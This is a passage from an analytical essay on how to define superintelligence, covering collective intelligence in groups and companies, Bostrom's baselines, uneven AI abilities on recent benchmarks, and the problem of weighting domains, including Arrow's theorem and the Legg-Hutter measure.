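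If Deutsch is right, there is no natural boundary above the human level, and superior minds differ from ours only in degree. Genewein and colleagues also treat intelligence as a continuum, and conclude that they can discuss superintelligence without fixing an exact threshold. The philosopher David Chalmers's definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces, requires a lead as great as the smartest human's over a mouse, but this is also a distance along a scale. Anyone who needed an exact threshold would have to choose one, and could defend a hundredfold speed-up over a fiftyfold one only by showing that it was more useful for some purpose. They would also have to decide which quantities to count, since a thousand times as much thinking per hour could come from one very fast mind or from a thousand ordinary people.

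## Humanity, companies and states as collective minds

A baby born 30,000 years ago and brought up in a modern city would probably become an ordinary adult. But people today can do things together that nobody could do then, such as vaccinating most of the world's children against measles or landing a probe on a moon of Saturn. This gain came much less from better brains than from farming, writing, trade and science, all of which built on the older invention of language.

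Bostrom's 2014 book opens with figures on how quickly humanity's productive capacity has grown. A few hundred thousand years ago, humanity needed about a million years to increase its productive capacity enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it needed two centuries, and the modern world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. These figures measure production, not thinking, but the two are connected because larger populations had more ideas, denser ones spread them faster, and some people could specialise.

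This is the largest and broadest gain in ability humans have ever made. Whether it has made humanity superintelligent depends mainly on the baseline.

### Collective superintelligence

Bostrom calls a group of minds a collective superintelligence only if its performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". He counts firms, countries, academic communities and even humankind as such systems, so a collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform all of them.

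In his view, a 50 per cent rise in world population would fall well short of superintelligence, and so would a teaching method that taught a six-hour school day's material in four hours. His clear example of superintelligence is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a genius like Einstein arises at least once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

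Actual human history falls between these examples. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. Bostrom says that for this reason alone, one could regard present humanity as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline". He adds that spoken language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, may have increased collective intelligence so much that another invention of equal impact would produce a collective superintelligence today.

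A thousandfold rise over 11,700 years averages one per cent every seventeen years. This resembles the series of one per cent drugs, except that people have lived through it. No generation would have noticed a step that made it superintelligent.

Humanity can exceed its own baseline only if the baseline is tied to a fixed date, and Bostrom chose the early twenty-first century. A Pleistocene date would be just as fixed, but humanity today would already be close to superintelligence by that standard. A recent date has the advantage that "superintelligence" then refers to something that has not happened yet.

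The 2014 definition is also less demanding than the one from 1998, which listed general wisdom among the things a superintelligence must be much better at. In 2014, Bostrom accepted that a collective superintelligence could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, yet fail to take precautions against a disaster that destroys it.

### Do more people make a cleverer group?

Bostrom expects MegaEarth to develop new ideas "at a furious pace". The pace depends on how much each extra person adds. Suppose, as with the drug, that a population's output of ideas is proportional to its size raised to the power *b*.

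| *b* | 50% more people | 1,000 times as many people | A million times as many (MegaEarth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times the output | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.25 | 1.1 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 1.04 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

If *b* is 0.5 or more, MegaEarth easily qualifies. If *b* is 0.1, its output is only four times ours, and it is doubtful that a fourfold difference is enough to meet the "vastly outstrips" standard.

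One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thinks *b* is close to zero. He compared four lists of significant advances and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientific journals rose by a similar factor. If the number of scientists did too, total output stayed about level. He blames the way science is organised, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so most good work goes unnoticed.

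He did not publish the data, and such lists are a poor measure. Someone who compiles the great discoveries of each decade may choose a similar number every time, however much scientists found out in that decade. Another participant asks whether anyone believes that shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would leave the rate of discovery unchanged. That seems very hard to believe, so *b* is probably well above zero.

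The same participant, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thinks problems have become harder. The first graphene experiment was fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking flawless sheets of graphene and boron nitride, wiring them up in exact positions, and then destroying the surface underneath. Bloom's finding that progress in computer chips now takes many more researchers supports this view.

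The two explanations make different predictions about MegaEarth. If scientists can't keep up with one another's work, its extra geniuses would add little from the start. If problems get harder, MegaEarth would advance much faster than us at first and slow down only after making the easier discoveries. By then it might be far enough ahead to count as superintelligent by our standard.

### General intelligence in small groups

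Psychologists have better data on small groups. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In their first study, forty groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements together and negotiated over limited resources. Then each group played draughts against a computer.

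Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A single factor, called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in scores, about as much as *g* usually does for individuals. It predicted how well groups played draughts, with a correlation of 0.52. The average intelligence of a group's members had a correlation of only 0.18 with how well the group played, which could easily be chance with so few groups. A second study of 152 groups also found a common factor. Across the two studies, *c* was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups whose members shared speaking turns more equally.

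Other researchers have disputed both the factor and its causes. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies in "The Structure of Group Task Performance" (2017) and argued that a general factor explains little of how well groups do on most tasks. In "Smart Groups of Smart People" (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, while turn-taking made no difference. But Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, pooled 22 studies of more than 5,000 people in "Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups" (2021). They again found a common factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. The evidence for some general group ability is fairly good, but its causes remain uncertain.

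Even if *c* is real, it ranks groups against other groups, as IQ ranks people against other people. It doesn't measure how much more intelligent a group is than a person, and findings from groups of five may not hold for a firm of 100,000.

*Superminds Test* (2026), a study of societies of AI agents, defines a group as collectively intelligent if it achieves a better result than its best member could alone. This definition sets no minimum margin, so it is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, but large groups can still fail it. A million agents gain nothing from being a group if they never read one another's output. Communication doesn't guarantee success either. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move and then voted on it. Kasparov won, even though his opponents had four months and the help of several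 strong young players.

### Are companies already superintelligent?

Companies beat their best members at some tasks. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Some writers conclude that superhuman minds already exist. Ramez Naam, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, wrote in 2010 that they are all around us, in the form of people working together with software and vast stores of knowledge. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe human intelligence as combining into "superintelligent social and organizational entities".

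AISafety.info accepts this only in a limited sense, because companies have neither speed nor quality superintelligence. No number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. Bostrom similarly doubts that an office building full of hacks could write anything as good as *In Search of Lost Time*. Large organisations can also be slow. *Superintelligence 5* points out that when someone steals chewing gum from a chain store, an employee stops the thief no faster than any other person would. The company may have thought cleverly about theft, but it did so months or years earlier, when it wrote its procedures.

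*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* reports a different objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He did not count organisations as intelligences of the relevant kind because they are less versatile than people; a lorry manufacturer, for instance, would probably be very bad at writing a novel.

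An aircraft manufacturer could also produce novels by hiring a novelist. A group that gives each task to whichever member does it best can match its best member at everything, provided it knows who that is. Humanity comes close to doing this, with the best physicist for physics and the best diplomat for diplomacy, so it meets a standard that no single person has ever met. But the definition of superintelligence requires it to greatly exceed that standard. Humanity greatly exceeds its best individuals at building airliners, because thousands of people can each work on a part, but it can't write better novels than its best novelist. A group's lead over individuals therefore depends on how easily people can divide up the work, and in many fields the lead is small or absent.

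It is also debatable whether a company is an intellect at all. Genewein and colleagues draw on *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can hold views of its own. Suppose three managers agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only safe, and one thinks it is only profitable. Two of the three therefore believe it is safe and two believe it is profitable, but two vote against launching. If the company follows the majority on each question, it contradicts itself. To be consistent, it has to adopt a view that the majority rejects on at least one question, and that view then belongs to the company more than to its members. A well-run company is therefore a fair candidate for an intellect. Humankind is a weaker candidate because it has no procedure for reaching a single view.

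### Why the threshold might not matter

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* was confused by Bostrom's two standards for superintelligence. A single mind has to greatly outperform people, but a group has to vastly outperform the best existing groups. The same performance could therefore qualify a machine but not an organisation, and the standard for organisations also changes over time. This raises the question of why crossing either threshold should matter.

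The participant added that if something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, much the same should happen when an organisation reaches it. Bostrom expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to improve itself faster and faster. Organisations have outperformed individuals for centuries and work hard to improve themselves, but none has taken off in this way.

Another participant replied that Bostrom's definitions are rough, and that he is really concerned about something outside humanity that could vastly outperform the whole human race at any task. Walmart and South Korea are more capable than any living person, across a wider range of problems, but neither is about to become too capable for its rivals to beat. For the same reason, the participant thinks, Bostrom would not worry much about an AI built in 2100 that was superintelligent by 2014 standards but stupid for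 its time.

This is a plausible account of what Bostrom cares about, but if it is right, most of the objection stands. The important comparison would then be with rivals alive at the time, whereas his definition of collective superintelligence uses a fixed date. The account also does not explain why an AI should improve itself explosively if organisations do not.

*Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's next post, summarises Bostrom's view, from his fourth chapter, that organisations are very hard to improve. People already put an enormous amount of work into improving them, yet the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. Software may be easier to improve because its developers can edit it, test the change and copy the result immediately, which a company can't do with its best engineer. A company's employees also want different things, a problem Bostrom thinks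 identical programs with a shared goal would avoid.

If that is right, the difference between an AI and a company of equal ability is how easily each can be improved. In that case, knowing that something has passed an intelligence threshold helps us predict what it will do next much less than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

### From one person to all of humanity

In describing how machine intelligence might grow, Bostrom replaces the single threshold with three levels, all fixed to about 2014.

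1. The human baseline is the ability of a representative adult with the information and technology then available in developed countries.
2. The civilisation baseline is the combined ability of all humanity.
3. "Strong superintelligence" is a level vastly greater than humanity's combined ability.

This is another meaning of "strong". The 1998 definition of strong superintelligence required qualitatively better thinking, but a large enough crowd of ordinary minds could meet the 2014 definition. MegaEarth might meet it without containing anyone more intelligent than Einstein.

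Most of the cases that people argue about fall in the enormous gap between the human baseline and the civilisation baseline. The woman with an IQ of 216 and a company with 100,000 employees would both greatly exceed the human baseline but remain far below the civilisation baseline. A machine exactly as capable as all of humanity in 2014 would be superintelligent by Bostrom's general definition, because it would greatly outperform the best human minds, but it would not be a strong superintelligence. Humanity, with the same ability, would not even count as a collective superintelligence.

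Bostrom also describes a "crossover", the point after which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far a company can be from this point. If Google's staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, making the search engine 10 per cent faster saves them only 0.05 per cent of their working time. Their next improvement therefore arrives only very slightly sooner.

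The crossover and strong superintelligence could come in either order. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* notes that if people keep getting more capable, a machine has to contribute more to outweigh their help, so the crossover rises. The level for strong superintelligence stays where it was in 2014. A machine could therefore be vastly more capable than all of humanity was in 2014 while the people of its own day still did most of the work of improving it.

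Another commenter would let all the levels rise over time. Bostrom's human baseline includes technological aids, and people come to take better aids for granted. A moving baseline is more useful for deciding whether a machine could overpower the people around it, but a fixed one is better for measuring how much ability has grown and for keeping the meaning of "superintelligence" the same across decades.

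### One humanity, several baselines

Present-day humanity shows how much depends on the comparison. Its ability is the same in every row of this table.

| Compared with | Does present-day humanity greatly exceed it? |
|---|---|
| Humanity in the Pleistocene | Nearly or already, depending on how much numbers, writing and science add |
| One typical adult today | Yes, in most fields |
| The best living person in each field | Yes where people can divide up the work, otherwise no |
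| Humanity today | No, since nothing can exceed itself |

A modern programmer and an ice-age hunter would each greatly exceed the other in some fields, but neither would do so in virtually all of them. The hunter could read tracks, find food and predict the weather in a forest where the programmer would be helpless, but would be just as lost in an office. If the programmer had a phone with a signal, she could look up which plants are poisonous and how to set a broken leg, and Bostrom's human baseline allows her to. But the hunter would then be competing with everyone who wrote down what she reads, and with the people who keep the network running.

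## AI models that beat experts at some tasks and fail at easy ones

People and the leading AI models of late 2026 each fail at things the other does easily, much as the ice-age hunter and the modern programmer would. In November, a mathematician working with one of these models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The same month, Google researchers published a picture of coffee mugs and reported that several models had failed to count the ones without steam.

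A model that can help prove such a theorem is far better at mathematics than most people, so there is little doubt that its margin in that field is large enough. It is less clear whether its abilities are broad enough, because "virtually all domains" does not specify how many weaknesses a mind may have or how bad they may be.

### A proof, a freelance market and an easy exam

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far that estimate can be from the true count. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November that he had found with the company's model, Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets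 a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the whole proof.

The proof was joint work between Alpöge and Claude, so it does not show exactly how good Claude is by itself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also has no version that people can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading the Lean code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain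 why a theorem is true as well as to establish it, so the achievement is uneven even within mathematics.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, from architecture to video animation. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent's automation rate, the share of projects that pass, was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. An update from the Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

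Fable 5.2 therefore falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five, even though it only has to match the professional's work to pass. But each project is compared with the work of a different specialist. A jeweller who can redesign an engagement ring probably can't animate an advertisement for a tree-care company, and hardly anyone could do 41 per cent of these jobs to a professional standard. So the model is far ahead of a typical adult at this kind of work. The index leaves out physical work and projects that involve dealing with people, so it does not test the social skills that Bostrom counts as part of intelligence.

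AI was also weak at judging the work. In a trial by the Center for AI Safety, an AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model, and a judge has to open the model to notice the fault. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the ordinary work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

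*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 544 questions chosen to be simple, to need no expertise, and to make a failure look absurd. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each family started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

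Simple arithmetic explains some of that fall. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row only 61 per cent. People make slips too, so a fair comparison would score them by the same rule. Because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, the scores probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But the errors were not random. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of them, and extra time to reason helped far less with perception than with text, which suggests a specific weakness.

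### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider calls AI systems with this mixture of abilities "savant systems". In "The Global Brain Argument", she contrasts them with "strict AGI", a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. A savant system is above that level in at least one ability and below it in others, so to become a strict AGI it would have to get worse at some things as well as better at others. Schneider therefore warns against waiting for a human-like machine as the sign that superintelligence is near, since AI may never pass through that stage.

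Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence", partly because many autistic people object to the stereotype behind the word "savant". Intelligence is familiar to the extent that it works like ours, so a dog's is more familiar to us than an octopus's. AI has a different architecture and history from any animal, and they see no reason to expect it to have the human combination of strengths and weaknesses. Others call the same pattern jagged. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that the business professor Ethan Mollick described the model as "jagged AGI".

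On this view, a single absurd mistake is poor evidence that a system lacks intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion is poor evidence that a person lacks general intelligence. Image-labelling programs can go wrong when somebody alters a picture in ways that no human would notice. Critics have taken this to show that the programs understand nothing, but one group of researchers found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see.

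This is a good defence of calling the models intelligent, but not of calling them superintelligent. A highly intelligent mind can have blind spots, but one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains must have very few, whatever their cause.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose dropping the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, they reject any definitive threshold for general intelligence, as well as any single score. The Legg-Hutter score, for example, gives simpler tasks more weight, which is one of many possible weightings. The usual list of tasks favours what people happen to be good at. Humans would do badly on a list based on dolphins' abilities, because we cannot find our way by echolocation.

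Weights can be less arbitrary when they are chosen for a purpose. Mazeika and colleagues use two measures for the same projects. The automation rate counts every project equally, while "dollars earned" weights each one by its price. The median price was $200 and the projects were worth about $144,000 in total. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50 per cent but earn at most $24,000, a sixth of the total. A manager who wants to know how many jobs to hand over should use the first measure, and an economist studying wages might prefer the second. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" allows this kind of choice, but he doesn't say whose interest he means.

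### Adding up uneven abilities

A hypothetical model might score +5 in mathematics, +3 in coding, −1 in vision and −0.5 in long projects, measured in standard deviations from the average person. There are at least three ways to combine these into an overall score. We could take an average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. We could use the model's lowest score, which requires it to do well in every domain. Or we could ignore a few of its worst domains and use the lowest remaining score.

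| Rule | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | (5 + 3 − 1 − 0.5) ÷ 4 | +1.6 |
| Average, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Every domain | lowest score | −1 |
| All but one domain | second-lowest score | −0.5 |
| All but two domains | third-lowest score | +3 |

The same model is well above the average person under one rule and well below under another. Good's 1965 definition covers all intellectual activities, so it uses the every-domain rule. Bostrom's "virtually all" is the all-but-a-few rule, but it doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed. That number matters here because allowing a second exception raises the model's score from −0.5 to +3.

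Even the averages need some care, because few people are equally strong in everything, so people's averages vary less than their scores in any one domain. If the correlation between each pair of domains is 0.5, the four-domain average has a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1 for a single domain. The model's average of +1.6 would then be about 2.1 standard deviations above the typical person's, ahead of 98 per cent of people instead of 95.

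The same model's results also depend on how we divide up the domains. Suppose we split mathematics into ten branches and coding into eight kinds of programming, and leave vision and long projects whole. If the model does as well in each part as it did in the whole subject, its equal-weighted average rises from +1.6 to +3.6, and it is at least three standard deviations ahead in 18 of the 20 domains.

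Published comparisons have the same problem. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, finds that one of the two new models beat the rival AIs on 13 of 15 score lines in Anthropic's launch table. But one test of office work takes up two of those 15 lines because Anthropic scored it by two methods, and Fable 5.2 leads on only one of them. Counting that test once would make the tally 13 of 14 or 12 of 14, depending on the method used.

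"Long projects" may not be a sensible domain. The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a professional and found that the models' success did not fall as the projects got longer. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some art and coding jobs that would have taken a person hours. A list of domains based on what people find hard can therefore misidentify a model's weaknesses.

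Measuring in standard deviations also exaggerates small failures at tasks that nearly everyone can do, because people's scores on those tasks vary so little. Suppose people count the mugs correctly 99 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A model that is right 96 per cent of the time is then three standard deviations below average, which looks very poor under the every-domain rule. If people average 50 per cent on a difficult exam, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 96 per cent puts the model only 2.3 standard deviations above average.

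### What voting theory adds

Combining several rankings into one is an old problem in the theory of elections. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could turn its members' preferences into a single ranking. Philosophers have since replaced the voters with criteria. Samir Okasha's "Theory Choice and Social Choice" (2011) treats accuracy, simplicity and scope as voters that rank scientific theories, and Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden apply similar tools to ordinary words in "Multidimensional Adjectives" (2024). Applied to intelligence, this approach would treat domains as voters that rank minds.

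| Domain | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Ann | Bea | Cat |
| Coding | Bea | Cat | Ann |
| Vision | Cat | Ann | Bea |

Ann could beat Bea in two domains out of three, while Bea beats Cat in two and Cat beats Ann in two. If "more intelligent" meant "better in most domains", Ann would be more intelligent than Bea, Bea more intelligent than Cat, and Cat more intelligent than Ann.

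Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Suppose we want a rule that combines the rankings from each domain into a consistent overall ranking, whatever those rankings are. A mind that is better in every domain should rank higher. The order of any two minds should depend only on how those two compare in each domain, and no single domain should always determine the overall ranking. With three or more minds, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all these conditions.

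One way out, which the economist Amartya Sen explored, is to use the sizes of the differences as well as the rankings. An average of standard deviations does this, but someone has to decide that one standard deviation in mathematics counts as much as one in vision, which is again a choice of weights. The other way is to give up on ranking everyone. We could call one mind more intelligent than another only if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. This rule, which economists call dominance, needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including the invented model and the average person.

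Arrow's theorem is less of a problem for defining "superintelligence" than it may seem, because comparing one machine with one human standard involves only two candidates, and the theorem applies only to three or more. Requiring a lead in "virtually all" domains is also much safer than requiring one in "most". If a mind must lead in at least 19 domains out of 20 to beat another, the comparisons can form a cycle only among twenty or more minds. Bostrom's wording therefore avoids most voting paradoxes, though we still have to agree on the list of domains and the number of exceptions.

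### When a wide lead is enough

This precision may be unnecessary if a mind is ahead at almost every task. People can agree that a castle is bigger than a cottage without agreeing whether to measure floor area or volume. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this kind of judgement when they say that chess programs are narrower than humans by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

The arithmetic supports the reply in some cases. Take a mind that scores +5 in nineteen domains and −1 in the twentieth, and let *w* be the weight of the weak domain. Its average is

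5(1 − *w*) − *w* = 5 − 6*w*

With equal weights the average is +4.7, and it stays at +3 or more unless the weak domain gets over a third of the total weight. Few people would give any one domain out of twenty that much. In Fine's terms, "this mind is at least three standard deviations ahead on average" would be true on every acceptable precisification, so nobody would have to choose among them. The four-domain model's average, by contrast, can be anything from −1 to +5, depending on the weights. If mathematics and coding are weighted equally with each other, and so are vision and long projects, the average reaches +3 only when mathematics and coding together get at least 79 per cent of the weight.

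The reply is weaker when other tasks depend on the missing ability. A mind that misreads pictures will also misread graphs, circuit diagrams and floor plans, so counting vision as one domain in twenty understates the damage. Unreliability also affects many tasks. Kelly and colleagues point out that people can hand over critical or automated work only if they are confident the model will succeed every time, and excellent average performance doesn't by itself justify that confidence.

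It also fails if most domains on the list are ones that machines are good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that future systems will excel at the kinds of tasks that graduate students and professors have traditionally taken pride in, while people will keep an advantage at other tasks as long as human and machine minds have different architectures.

Some of those advantages are shrinking quickly. The best score on the freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cited manual dexterity as something AI struggles with, but Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of robots controlled by Fable 5.2 that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. These gains don't show that every gap will close. For now, the reply works if we compare the models with a typical adult on written tasks, but not if we compare them with specialists across the freelance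 market, where the models still lose more often than they win.

### Uneven gains in people

Most people's mental abilities go together to some extent, so changing the weight given to each ability usually makes little difference to how people compare. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, was one exception. He could recall the contents of thousands of books but needed his father's help with everyday tasks.

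An enhancement might not follow the usual pattern either. The gains from iodine and the twentieth-century rise in test scores were both uneven across abilities. As long as no ability declines, the weight given to each one affects only the size of the average gain. A drug that raised memory alone by two standard deviations would raise the average of ten equally weighted abilities by 0.2, or by 1 if memory counted for half.

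If one ability rises while another falls, whether intelligence has increased overall can depend on how much weight each ability is given. In Pietschnig and colleagues' Austrian study, selective attention rose by 0.12 standard deviations and sustained attention may have fallen by 0.27. If these two make up attention, it improved overall only if sustained attention counts for less than about 31 per cent of the total. A teacher and an air traffic controller might reasonably give sustained attention different weights.

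Large uneven gains are a reason to prefer Bostrom's rule, which requires a lead in virtually all domains, to an average. Hsu imagined people 100 standard deviations above the norm. If a woman had all of that advantage in mathematics and was ordinary in nineteen other domains, her equal-weighted average would be +5, the same as for someone five standard deviations ahead in everything. But she would be no better than her neighbours at giving advice, learning a language or noticing that a friend was upset. Further gains in mathematics would keep raising her average but would bring her no closer to meeting Bostrom's rule.

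## Thresholds stated in numbers

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how large an intellect's lead over humans must be, or in how many domains it may lack that lead. Several researchers have proposed numbers for one or the other, usually to judge whether a machine is superintelligent, but most of their rules could also apply to a person. Under the loosest rule, an average person who took Bostrom's one per cent drug would be "superhuman", while under the strictest, even someone far cleverer than everyone alive would not be superintelligent.

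In the most detailed recent proposal, from Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that is far more capable across nearly all of them. They use a theoretical measure of intelligence as a guide and argue that it makes an exact threshold unnecessary, but they also describe a fairly specific threshold.

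### The Legg-Hutter score

The measure comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both also worked on the DeepMind report, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, an exam or a job. It responds to what the agent does and rewards the agent for doing well. The agent's score is

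Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set *E*

- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far, including "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".
- μ is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
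- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

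To see how the weights work, suppose there were only three environments and two people to compare.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Ann's expected reward | Bea's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fairly simple | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Complicated | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.325** | **0.301** |

Ann gets the higher score, even though she can do nothing in the complicated environment and Bea is perfect there. Legg and Hutter accept results of this kind. By their measure, the chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because that program can learn a little about almost anything.

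A threshold for superintelligence of, say, 0.9 on this scale would be hard to apply, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the score as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

A cut-off would also depend on the programming language. The shortest program for an environment may be 50 bits long in one language and 150 in another. The extra 100 bits divide the environment's weight by 2<sup>100</sup>, so the difference matters here, although mathematicians often ignore such differences because their size has a fixed limit for any two languages. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of language can bring the score of any agent that a computer could run as close as we like to the maximum. It can also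 bring the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score in the original language, as close as we like to the minimum. Their proof uses a contrived language that gives enormous weight to a world that punishes the agent forever if it departs from a chosen way of behaving. Nobody would use that language in practice, but the right language has not been established, so a score of 0.9 means little by itself.

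### Does a continuum need a threshold?

Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally, but take from it the idea that intelligence varies continuously, from agents that act at random up to AIXI, with AGI and ASI as two regions on this continuum. They argue that to discuss how technology might get from AGI to ASI, we need only a rough idea of each region and a significant difference in score between them, not the exact point where either begins.

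This is reasonable for their purpose. A historian can explain how villages grow into cities without deciding what population makes a place a city. But a government that gives cities extra powers has to set a threshold, and so does anyone who wants to know whether a particular gain in human intelligence is enough to count as superintelligence. The continuum also leaves open how large a "significant difference" is, which is the same question as how much counts as "greatly".

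According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. If that is right, and if people could learn to do well in most of the simpler environments, a superintelligence might score only slightly higher than people, because its advantage would lie in complex environments that barely affect the score.

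### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

An AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it is hard to say whether that is one mind or many. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing ASI with large groups. Under their threshold, ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which gives it about a year or less to solve the problem.

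| Experts | Years | Person-years | Equivalent in 40-year careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 300,000 | 7,500 |
| 90,000 | 10 | 900,000 | 22,500 |

The summary at the end of the same report gives only "thousands" of experts and a period of "years". Two thousand experts working for three years would put in 6,000 person-years, less than a hundredth of the highest figure in the table. The report's continuum argument makes this imprecision acceptable for its purposes, but a candidate could easily meet the lower threshold and not the higher one.

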